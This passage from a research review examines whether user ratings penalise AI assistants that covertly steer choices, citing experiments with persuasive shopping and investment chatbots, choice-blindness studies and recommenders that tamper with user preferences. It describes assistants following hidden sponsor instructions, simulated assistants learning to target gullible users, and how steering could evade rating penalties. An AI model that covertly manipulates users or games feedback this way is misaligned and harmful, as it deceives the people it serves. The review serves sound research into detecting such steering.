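People who notice the steering may lower their ratings by up to 5.8 times as much as the others raise theirs. This limit depends heavily on the detection rate we use.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Largest ratio of loss to gain at which ratings reward steering |
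|---|---|---|
| 61% | Two products, assistant based on GPT-4 | 0.6 |
| 22.3% | Books, open persuasion | 3.5 |
| 14.6% | Books, concealed persuasion | 5.8 |
| About 4% | Books, concealed persuasion, corrected for false alarms | About 22 |

In the earlier invented example, steering lowered a user's rating by 1.2 points if they noticed it and raised the rating by 0.1 if they didn't. With those values, the concealed persuasion would lower the average rating if 14.6% of people noticed it, but raise the average if only 4% did.

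Salvi and colleagues compare ratings between versions of the shop, not between people who noticed the bias and people who didn't, so we can't calculate g and l from their results, but the labelled version allows a rough guess. The label didn't change how the assistants argued, but 17.6 percentage points more people reported bias than with unlabelled persuasion, and the average experience rating was 0.13 points lower. If the extra noticing caused the whole drop, noticing lowered a person's rating by about 0.13/0.176, or three-quarters of a point.

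That would put g + l at about 0.74. Ratings would then reward the concealed persuasion only if the gain g exceeded 0.74 × 0.146, or about 0.11 points. With the corrected detection rate of 4%, a gain of about 0.03 would be enough. This guess is shaky because the 0.13-point drop is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, the two groups took part in different months, and a warning may annoy people for other reasons. Still, it suggests that a very small increase in user satisfaction could lead training to favour steering that few users detect.

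### Debriefing as a test

Debriefing, or telling participants afterwards what the researchers did to them, gives them information that users never have when they give ordinary feedback. If participants then value their choice less, the steering made them worse off in a way their earlier ratings did not reflect.

After the shopping task, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book or take $1 instead. They then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The last column gives the share of those who first kept the book and then exchanged it for cash.

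| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after debriefing | Keepers who changed to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 8% |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 16% |

Before the debriefing, people who had used a persuasive assistant kept their books about as often as anyone else. This fits their ratings, since they had no complaint about their purchases. The debriefing lowered the share who kept the book by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by three points in the neutral chat group. The one-point drop in the search group was not statistically significant.

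Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by the choices that persuasion had produced. This is true of participants who initially kept the book, about five in six of whom kept it again. But most participants preferred a dollar from the start, even though the books cost $7.40 on average.

The figure of one in six may also understate the reaction among keepers who had picked a sponsored book, because many keepers had picked a book without sponsorship and had less reason to change their minds. If 40.7% of the keepers in the concealed group had a sponsored book, the same share as in the whole group, and only these people switched to cash, then nearly four in ten of them gave up their book after learning the truth. We would need data on individual choices to know whether this happened.

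There are at least three reasons why people might keep a book after learning that the assistant had pushed it:

- **The book suited them.** The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and every book on display was among the closest matches to the participant's request.
- **They had become committed to it.** They had just told the researchers that they liked it, and people tend to stay consistent. In experiments on choice blindness, people even defend choices that they never made.
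- **The harm was small.** In a pilot study, almost everybody took the cash when the researchers offered $2, so the difference between one book and another was probably worth very little to most participants.

Each reason has a different implication for satisfaction feedback. If the book suited the reader, a high rating was correct. If the reader had become committed to the choice, even a hindsight rating will be too high, because the reader is defending a decision. If the harm was small, the experiment can't show how people react to a serious mistake. The choice between a book and a dollar can't distinguish between these reasons. Letting participants swap their book for another from the catalogue would have helped, because someone who likes the book but would have preferred a different one can only show that by swapping.

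Participants in the labelled group had already been told that the assistant was promoting books, yet their keep rate fell by as much as in the other persuasion groups. Either they hadn't taken in the labels, or part of the drop was a reaction to hearing that they had been in a study of manipulation. In the second case, the drop after debriefing overstates how much people mind the steering itself.

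### Steering people to a strictly worse choice

People have different tastes in books, so recommending a sponsored novel may harm nobody. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, removed this ambiguity by using two investment funds, one of which always pays more than the other.

Participants decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Fund A charged 2 units on every purchase and took 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. For a person investing all 100 units each time, A leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units per period before any growth, and B leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. Both funds grow at the same rate, so choosing A costs this investor about 2% whatever the market does. B is better for anyone who invests at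 least 67 units, and A is better for anyone who invests less.

A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini advised investors while following hidden instructions to favour one of the funds, which the researchers picked at random. In a second version, the researchers presented it as the chatbot of the investor's bank and disclosed that the bank could earn a bonus from the investor's choice, but not which fund would trigger it. About 300 investors took part in each combination, and another 300 received no advice.

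| Advice | Investors who chose the better fund | Satisfaction with the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | – |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the better fund | 87.2% | 4.08 |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34.4% | 3.75 |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the better fund | 90.0% | 3.98 |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the worse fund | 35.2% | 3.76 |

The chatbot could mislead even people who would have chosen well without it. Among those for whom B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted A. Disclosing the bank's interest did not significantly change people's choices.

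Unlike in the book experiment, ratings here were clearly lower when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Investors' satisfaction was 0.33 points lower for the neutral chatbot and 0.22 points lower for the bank's. The chatbot promoting the better fund is a fair stand-in for an honest adviser, since the same model picked that fund in 99% of test cases when the researchers simply asked for the better one. A company that trained on these satisfaction scores would therefore push its model towards the honest recommendation.

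This is the strongest evidence here that satisfaction feedback can penalise steering. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms treat unusually low satisfaction as a reason to audit an assistant. But they add that satisfaction can't establish whether advice is bad and should only supplement a direct comparison of the products.

But the experiment did not measure whether investors noticed the steering, so the result doesn't show that people penalise steering they haven't noticed. The lower average rating may come from investors who saw through the advice. With the neutral chatbot, 34% of investors rejected its advice when it promoted the worse fund and 13% when it promoted the better one. If those who rejected the advice rated it about 1.5 points lower than those who followed it, that alone would produce the whole 0.33-point gap. For the bank's chatbot, a difference of 0.9 points would be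 enough. In that case, investors who followed the bad advice would have been as satisfied as those who followed the good advice.

If the model can't tell investors apart, it doesn't matter for training which of them lowered the average. But an assistant that can guess who will check the fees could avoid the penalty by steering only the others. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, assistants learned to target gullible users in this way.

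Ratings may depend on what users can check, which would explain the difference between the funds and the books. Investors could see both fees and work out with some arithmetic that the chatbot's argument was wrong, but a reader can't calculate which novel they would have enjoyed more. Our laptop buyer is somewhere in between, because they could check the $150 saving as easily as a fund's fee if the assistant hadn't left out the rival's price.

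### Promoting an opinion

An assistant that secretly promotes a view can influence people who never asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

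Writing assistants may be a harder case for satisfaction feedback than shopping assistants. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence is likely to judge it by whether it saves time and reads well, and a slanted sentence can do both. The text also carries the writer's own name, so they can easily mistake the assistant's opinion for their own. These are reasons to expect that few writers will notice the slant and that it will lower their ratings only slightly, but a change in writers' opinions doesn't by itself show how satisfied they were.

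*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied trust in an assistant with a hidden view. British participants consulted an assistant based on GPT-5.4 about flood barriers in an invented city. The assistant had secret instructions to argue that experts had exaggerated the risk, without openly disagreeing with them. For some participants, it tailored its answers to their occupation, field of study and hobbies. The researchers did not reveal the hidden instructions to participants even after the experiment, which they considered low-risk because the city, the barriers and the budget were fictional.

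Like ordinary users, these participants were never debriefed, so they could not revise their trust in light of what the assistant had been doing. A real city might not discover the mistake for years, because a flood barrier that is too low works until the water rises above it.

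## Satisfaction after manipulated choices in consumer research

Long before AI assistants existed, researchers studied how people feel about choices that someone else has shaped. They used card tricks, pre-ticked boxes, confusing web pages and real financial advisers. In some of these experiments, they knew what each person wanted before the influence began, which researchers rarely know when a chatbot influences people.

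### People who defend choices they never made

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace what a person chose with what the person rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

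Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps immediately. The total rises to at most 26% if we include people who said at the end that they had noticed something. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found both kinds equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman.

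This limits what a company can learn from survey comments. A buyer's detailed, sincere account of why they like a laptop doesn't show that they would have chosen it without the steering.

The choice of face had no consequences for participants, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick in a Swedish supermarket for *Magic at the marketplace*. They asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and two teas, then to taste or smell their favourite again and explain why they preferred it. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider inside, so an experimenter could turn them over and serve the rejected product. Each shopper had only one product swapped, either the jam or the tea.

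Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately and said afterwards that they had noticed another 6% or 7%. In a further 12% of cases, they remarked that the sample seemed different the second time, perhaps stronger or sweeter, but didn't realise it was the other product. Even if all of these count as detection, two-thirds of the swaps went unnoticed. Shoppers missed more than half of the swaps between the most dissimilar pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam.

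Shoppers who missed a swap were about as confident in their choice as shoppers who got what they had chosen, with an average rating of 8 out of 10 for both products. But the comparison covers only about 140 tastings of each product, and the ratings varied enough that it probably would not have detected a drop of half a point.

Indifference doesn't seem to explain why shoppers missed the swaps. Hall and colleagues promised half of them the jam or tea they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them more alert. With tea, shoppers who expected a gift noticed only 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% for the others, and with jam there was no difference. Hall and colleagues think the shoppers without a gift probably claimed to have noticed swaps when they hadn't. They also doubt that many shoppers noticed and kept quiet, because people often reacted with surprise or disbelief when told of the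 trick, before being asked about it one last time.

A swap happens after people have chosen, so they can compare what they receive with what they remember choosing. The laptop buyer has no earlier choice to compare with, because the assistant influenced the decision before the buyer made it. Other things being equal, steering should therefore be harder to notice than a swap, although someone spending $850 will probably pay more attention than someone tasting free jam.

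Choice blindness extends beyond faces and food. Hall and colleagues mention a then-unpublished experiment in which people chose between products such as laptops from lists of good and bad points. The researchers then changed many of these points, and people discussed their choice without noticing. Other researchers have found the effect in choices made by touch. In an experiment on moral issues, where people might be expected to know their own views, participants noticed about half of the changes.

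### When people come to like what they received

A swap can also change what people like afterwards. Psychologists had long believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In their studies, people rated some items, chose between two of them and then rated them again, usually giving the chosen item a higher rating the second time. Chen and Risen objected that this could happen even if the choice changed nothing, because a rating is a noisy measure of what someone likes. If a person rates paintings A and B the same and then chooses A, they probably liked A more all along, and a second rating is likely to show this.

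In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly selecting which choices to reverse. Forty people chose between pairs of faces, and the experimenters swapped three of each person's choices. Participants explained each of these choices and rated both faces from 1 to 10. They then chose from the same pairs again, without any swaps, and finally rated every face separately.

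| Measure | No swap | Unnoticed swap | Noticed swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93.3% | 43.8% | 82.5% |
| First rating: originally chosen face minus rejected face | +1.49 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Final rating: originally chosen face minus rejected face | +1.20 | +0.09 | +0.50 |

After an unnoticed swap, people chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

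The first ratings are similar to those a company collects when it asks customers how much they like a product. Without a swap, people gave the face they had chosen an average of 5.8 and the one they had rejected 4.3. When the experimenter handed them a rejected face as if they had chosen it, they gave it an average of 5.5. Presenting the face as their own choice closed about four-fifths of the gap, even though the 5.5 average includes swaps that people noticed. The remaining 0.3-point difference could be due to chance.

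Most of the change in preference seems to come from people believing they chose the face, rather than from looking at it for longer. In a second experiment, the researchers openly gave some participants the photograph they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. These participants chose their original face again 78% of the time, compared with about 62% after a secret swap.

After unnoticed swaps, people at first preferred the face they had been tricked into accepting, which could inflate hindsight ratings. By the final rating of the session, they liked the two faces about equally. The experiment ended there, so we don't know what the same people would have thought a month later.

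Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people also rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. They were very confident that the outcome was wrong, and the mistake changed their later preferences. So a low rating may reflect a mistake in reaching the outcome rather than a bad outcome. A company that treats every unexplained complaint as a sign of steering would sometimes penalise honest advice.

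### Defaults that people can see

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and it often strongly influences what people choose. Michaelsen's thesis *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges* includes three online experiments, run with two colleagues, on how people feel about choices that a default has influenced. The experiments had 2,083 participants in total.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined renting an apartment and chose between standard versions of ten appliances and environmentally friendly versions that added a few dollars to the rent. In the third, participants could donate a real 20-cent bonus to hurricane relief. Some people found the green or charitable option already selected, some found the opposite option selected, and some had to choose without a default. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction with their choice on a nine-point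 scale. The table compares the first group with the group that had no default.

| Experiment | Choices with the option pre-selected | Choices with no default | Satisfaction with the option pre-selected | Satisfaction with no default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances, first experiment | 6.75 of 10 green | 4.23 of 10 green | 8.13 | 7.78 |
| Appliances, second experiment | 7.46 of 10 green | 4.72 of 10 green | 7.97 | 7.72 |
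| Donating the bonus | 44.4% donated | 35.5% donated | 8.02 | 7.93 |

Michaelsen and colleagues combined the three experiments and found that satisfaction was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the default than without one (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.25). This result is more informative than the usual finding of no significant difference, because the interval excludes any drop in satisfaction. People also felt just as much in control of their decision with the default.

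The small rise does not establish the stronger claim that satisfaction feedback rewards steering, because these defaults led people towards things that many of them approve of. People who donated were more satisfied than those who kept the money, whichever format they had seen. A default that adds an overpriced warranty to a laptop order might not raise satisfaction.

The appliance experiments also provide little evidence about influence that people miss, because the researchers excluded participants who couldn't correctly report how the choice had been set up. In the first experiment, this removed far more people from the group with green options already selected, leaving 60 members compared with 115 in each of the other groups. The results may therefore be missing the people whose satisfaction matters most for undetected steering. The donation experiment did not exclude people for this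 reason, and satisfaction was almost the same with and without the default.

In the second and third experiments, half the participants first read a message explaining how the format tends to influence people and in which direction. The message did not significantly change what people chose or how satisfied they were. In the donation experiment, it lowered their sense of control from 7.99 to 7.84 on a nine-point scale and made them somewhat more likely to see the format as an attempt to influence them. They did not object to the format significantly more.

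However, 38% of those who received the message in the second experiment and 47% in the third failed a question about what it meant. Among those who understood it in the donation experiment, 42.6% donated with the default and 41.9% without one. So the default may have lost most of its effect on people who understood the message, although each group had only about a hundred people.

These experiments suggest that l, the rating penalty in the break-even condition, can be close to zero when people don't mind the direction of the influence. Satisfaction feedback would then fail to penalise even influence that users notice. A sponsor could exploit this by attaching its product to a cause that users like.

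A few results are less favourable to defaults. Michaelsen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2020), in which 139 people chose a hypothetical health insurance plan. When there were three plans, people scored lower on one of three measures of autonomy if a plan was already selected. The difference disappeared when there were nine plans. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy*, 451 people only imagined answering a question. Those who imagined an answer already selected, or a note on what most people answer, tended to expect less autonomy, but the difference was not significant.

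### Deceptive designs and the backlash threshold

Some companies use defaults and other website features against their customers. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse people, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested mild and aggressive dark patterns on large, representative samples of Americans.

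The researchers offered participants a service that protects against identity theft. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, many inadvertently signed up for protection they didn't want. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception at the end.

Mild dark patterns more than doubled the rate of subscription sign-ups compared with a plain offer, without making people noticeably angrier. Aggressive ones roughly quadrupled the rate but provoked a strong backlash.

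In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 visitors sign up after a plain offer, 220 after a mild dark pattern and 400 after an aggressive one, and only the aggressive one lowers satisfaction. A company that looks only at sales will choose the aggressive version. One that also rejects any design that lowers satisfaction will choose the mild version. Satisfaction feedback then prevents 180 of the 300 sign-ups that the aggressive version would have added to the plain offer's total, but allows the other 120.

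So the feedback rules out the worst design, but it also points the company to the version that customers are least likely to complain about. A filter against lying had a similar effect in the booking simulation, although the pressure to deceive there came from ratings rather than sales. Nothing in the dark-pattern results suggests that people liked the mild version more than the plain offer, so a company training on satisfaction alone would have no reason to switch from the plain offer to the mild version.

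Some people may have noticed the pressure in the mild version but thought it normal for a website, as readers in the e-book experiment may have done with labelled advertising. The researchers also measured the reaction before anyone could receive a bill. A real subscriber might discover the charge a month later and cancel, so retention could be a better way to detect this trick than an immediate rating.

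Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people, so an assistant could target them as the simulated assistants targeted gullible users. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were especially effective. Hiding information is the easiest of these for a shopping assistant, which can leave a product out.

### Advice that clients cannot judge

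Economists sometimes sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Shoppers can judge the colour of a shirt before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it. They can't judge the quality of credence goods, such as car repairs, even after use. The advice to buy the laptop is a credence good, though the laptop itself isn't, since the buyer soon learns whether it handles video editing.

Retirement advice is an even stronger example of a credence good, because its results emerge over decades and depend on markets, health and luck, and the client never sees how a different plan would have turned out. In its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, compared clients' opinions of such advice with expert grades.

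The study covered 64 people aged 50 to 68 who wanted advice for their own retirement and found their own advisers. The Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2012) records that they paid for the advice themselves and received only a token incentive for taking part. ASIC graded each piece of advice as good, adequate or poor, using standards it had developed with 12 people from the industry, the financial ombudsman service and a consumer panel.

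ASIC graded 39% of the advice as poor, 58% as adequate and 3% (two cases) as good. The clients rated the advice much higher. InvestSMART, an Australian investment website, reported that 86% called their advice good quality, 5% called it poor, and 81% trusted it "a lot". In its summary, ASIC (2012) reports that clients rated their advisers and the advice highly even when the advice was poor.

These percentages imply that about 25 of the 64 clients received poor advice, but only about three of the 64 called their advice poor. Even if all three were among the 25, at most 12% of the poorly advised clients recognised the problem. Only about nine clients gave any answer other than "good quality", so at least 16 of the 25 must have called their poor advice good.

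The harm could have been serious. Advice graded as poor lacked the reasonable basis that the law requires. In the advice that ASIC graded as poor or adequate, some advisers told clients to switch products without mentioning what they would lose, and others did not discuss their clients' debts. In about 44% of all the written advice, the adviser did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement.

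Poor advice can come from carelessness as well as steering, as when an adviser forgets to ask about debts. But ASIC found cases where commissions and fees based on the amount invested had influenced the recommendations, and advisers received such payments in 78% of the cases. ASIC's *Survey finds quality of advice on super still needs improvement* (2006) describes an earlier, larger survey of 306 examples of advice on superannuation, the Australian system of retirement saving. A Parliament of Australia report notes that unreasonable advice was three to six times more likely where the adviser had a conflict of interest. We would expect this pattern if payments were steering the advice, although advisers with conflicts may also differ in other ways.

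Sixty-four cases is a small sample for judging the gap between clients and experts, and nobody randomly assigned clients to good or bad advisers. A client may also call advice good because the adviser was patient and clear, which an expert reading the file can't see. Some early reports counted all advice rated below "good" as a failure, giving a 97% failure rate that InvestSMART (2012) called overblown because most of the advice was adequate. The main finding doesn't depend on that figure, because clients overlooked most of the poor advice too.

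The project to check the advice independently took four full-time staff ten months, or more than half a month of one person's work per client, and ASIC brought in further help. Satisfaction surveys cost far less, which helps explain why a company might rely on them.

In a speech about the study, ASIC (2012) reported that some clients who had received better advice gave it lower ratings than other clients gave poor advice. The advisers had told these clients that some of their goals were unrealistic and that they needed to control their debts, save more or work longer. This resembles the simulated booking assistant, which got lower ratings when it admitted that a booking had failed. If many clients react this way, a firm that promotes its best-rated advisers will favour those who leave out bad news. ASIC did not say in the speech how many clients reacted this way, and with only two pieces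 of advice graded as good, the study is too small to estimate how much honesty lowers an adviser's ratings.

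## Ratings, surveys and retention in recommender systems

A regulator can check 64 pieces of financial advice by hand, but a large website suggests too many films, posts and products for anyone to check them all. For more than two decades, the companies behind recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, have therefore relied on clicks, ratings, surveys and return visits. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and pauses of at least two minutes. Most of the experiments on assistants described so far ended within a single session, whereas some research on recommenders followed real users for weeks.

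### Predictions that change the ratings

Many recommenders show users a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, and later ask for their own. The company then treats the user's rating as independent evidence of what that person likes. Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) by asking people to rate films a second time. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move towards it.

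Those people were recalling films they had seen, and a vague memory may be easy to influence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore collected ratings immediately after viewing in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). In their first experiment, everyone watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some saw an invented prediction of 4.5 or 1.5 stars, either before or after the episode. Each group had about 30 people.

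| Prediction shown | Average rating of the episode |
|---|---|
| 4.5 stars, before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5 stars, after watching | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5 stars, after watching | 2.88 |
| 1.5 stars, before watching | 2.78 |

The false predictions moved ratings by about as much when people saw them after the episode. Those predictions can't have changed how much people enjoyed watching it, so they probably changed the rating people thought appropriate.

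In the second experiment, a working recommender predicted how each of 197 people would rate a programme, and the researchers raised or lowered some of these predictions by 1.5 stars. People shown a raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 stars above the recommender's original prediction, and people shown a lowered one rated it 0.12 stars below. The third experiment used jokes and many different distortions. On average, each extra star in the displayed prediction raised the user's rating by about 0.35 stars.

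When a predicted rating pulls a person's own rating toward it, the recommender looks more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a film three stars, but the system predicts four, and seeing that prediction raises their rating to 3.35. The company then records an error of 0.65 stars instead of one. The biased rating also goes back into the system as data about what this person likes.

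At that rate, inflating a prediction by 0.3 stars would raise the rating by 0.1, the same as the gain from unnoticed steering assumed in the earlier break-even example. The comparison is loose because these people were rating a programme or a joke, whereas users who give satisfaction feedback on an assistant are rating the adviser. But if a company judges its recommender by the ratings of what it recommends, inflated predictions would make the recommender look better in the same way.

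*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that using an algorithm to correct ratings after users had given them was "very problematic", most likely because a prediction's influence on ratings varies between users and items. Some ways of displaying recommendations reduced the bias while people were giving their ratings, which worked better than removing it afterwards.

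Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, which counts against the idea that users can't penalise a manipulative system. A user who detects the manipulation has a reason to be less satisfied with the recommender, even while their ratings of individual films drift towards its false predictions. A company that asks only about the films would miss this dissatisfaction, so it should also ask what users think of the recommender.

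Suspicion of a recommender can also weaken its influence. When Adomavicius and colleagues described their recommender as still in testing and its predictions as tentative, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant.

Detection is easier with film ratings, however, because people who have already seen a film have their own opinion to compare with a strange prediction, and the laptop buyer does not.

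### Simulated recommenders that change their users

A displayed prediction can distort one rating, but a recommender that makes repeated recommendations to the same person might earn more reward by changing what that person likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper and one that does. A system could learn to tamper if it can influence users' opinions and would earn more reward by doing so, a condition that builds on the control incentives discussed earlier. To decide whether a system does tamper, they imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If the real system ever makes a different recommendation from the imagined one, it is exploiting its influence.

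One study simulated readers of political news. The recommender showed each reader 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This assumption was based on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarise people.

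With left-wing readers, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. Then it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it used the same strategy on partisan readers who were not in its training. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their preferences.

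A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose 22 posts remain once the recommender knows that a reader is strongly left-wing. Showing only left-wing posts gets 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing seven right-wing posts first is enough to raise the reader's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%. Those seven get 0.7 clicks and the remaining 15 get 11.25, for a total of about 12. The recommender loses about two clicks while showing the right-wing posts and gains about five afterwards.

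A system trained only on the next click would avoid the seven right-wing posts, so the longer horizon is what makes tampering worthwhile here.

But the simulated readers never notice the steering, complain about it or leave. If each unwanted right-wing post gave the reader a 5% chance of closing the app for good, about 30% of readers would leave during those seven posts. The expected total would fall to about 8.5 clicks, slightly fewer than the honest strategy gets. A fairly small reaction from users would therefore remove the incentive to steer in this example, but the simulation can't show how real users would react.

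Tampering also gained few extra clicks in the simulation. A crude strategy that showed random posts for the first third of the session, then only posts from the source with the best record, collected a similar number, though its random posts may have polarised some readers by accident. Repeated training still kept producing the tampering strategy, so a company can't assume that training will produce a harmless strategy when a harmful one gets about as many clicks.

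Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, studied deliberate steering, in which the designer chooses the direction. In simulations where users could leave, he rewarded some recommenders for polarising users and others for bringing their views closer together. He presents this as a warning about future systems and does not try to prove that any platform does it now. The difference from user tampering matters for satisfaction feedback because a recommender trained on clicks changes users only in ways that produce more clicks, while a sponsor may want a change that does not affect clicks.

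#### Penalising changes in preferences

One response is to penalise the recommender for shifting users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and two colleagues proposed doing this before a system reaches the public. They train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare these predictions with a standard for safe changes, such as how preferences would develop without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained to stay close to this standard avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

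This approach assumes that past clicks are enough to infer people's preferences and how they change. It also requires a defensible account of natural preference change. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons and starts reading more political posts. A recommender that kept relying on the user's old preferences would serve them badly, but one that follows every change has an incentive to cause the changes.

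The penalty would also miss the laptop case, because the buyer's preferences haven't shifted. They want a cheap laptop for video editing both before and after the conversation. The assistant has changed only their beliefs about which laptops are available.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Simulated readers behave as their designers decide, so we also need studies of real readers. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

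Comparing the algorithm's selection with recent tweets from followed accounts helps separate the algorithm's effect from people's own choices, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either set. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Participants' answers | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent tweets |
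|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |

In earlier randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. But when Milli and colleagues asked people which tweets they wanted to see, they did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected.

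The results also raise a doubt about retention, because a feed can apparently keep people coming back while making them angrier. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find algorithms that bring users back, and assumed that people return to what makes them feel good. Instead, readers reported more of all four emotions.

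The study supports using surveys, since they exposed a problem that engagement had hidden. But it doesn't show that surveys detect influence people haven't noticed. Participants could see that a tweet was angry, and they answered a direct question about how it made them feel about the other side. The questions covered single tweets, so we don't know whether participants had realised that their usual feed was affecting their opinions, or how satisfied they were with that feed as a whole.

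### Ranking by what users say they value

If people don't want what they engage with, a platform could instead rank posts by what they say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by building a third timeline for each participant from the collected tweets that the person valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to political opponents. It may also have reinforced people's existing views, because they tended to value tweets that agreed with them. Ranking posts this way could replace steering through outrage with milder steering through agreement, which people also reward in assistants.

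YouTube has used surveys in its recommendations for years. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 company blog post, the engineering executive Cristos Goodrow explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time as valued only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never answer, so the company trains a model to predict their ratings. This model is similar to the reward models used for assistants, and it likewise depends on what the people who answered were able to judge.

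Researchers have suggested other ways to give considered opinions more weight. Milli and colleagues describe one method that counts passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they value. Another uses data on when users return to the platform to infer whether its recommendations match what they want on reflection.

All these methods assume that people judge content better when they think carefully than when they click on impulse. That is plausible for an angry tweet or a misleading headline, because the reader has already seen what is wrong with it. But reflection doesn't help with information that never reached the user. A viewer can think carefully about a one-sided documentary and still give it five stars if they can't tell which facts it left out.

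### Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed

Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to single tweets. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured how weeks of exposure affected users' opinions. In the summer of 2023, after Twitter became X, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

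About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. The table compares those who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
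| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

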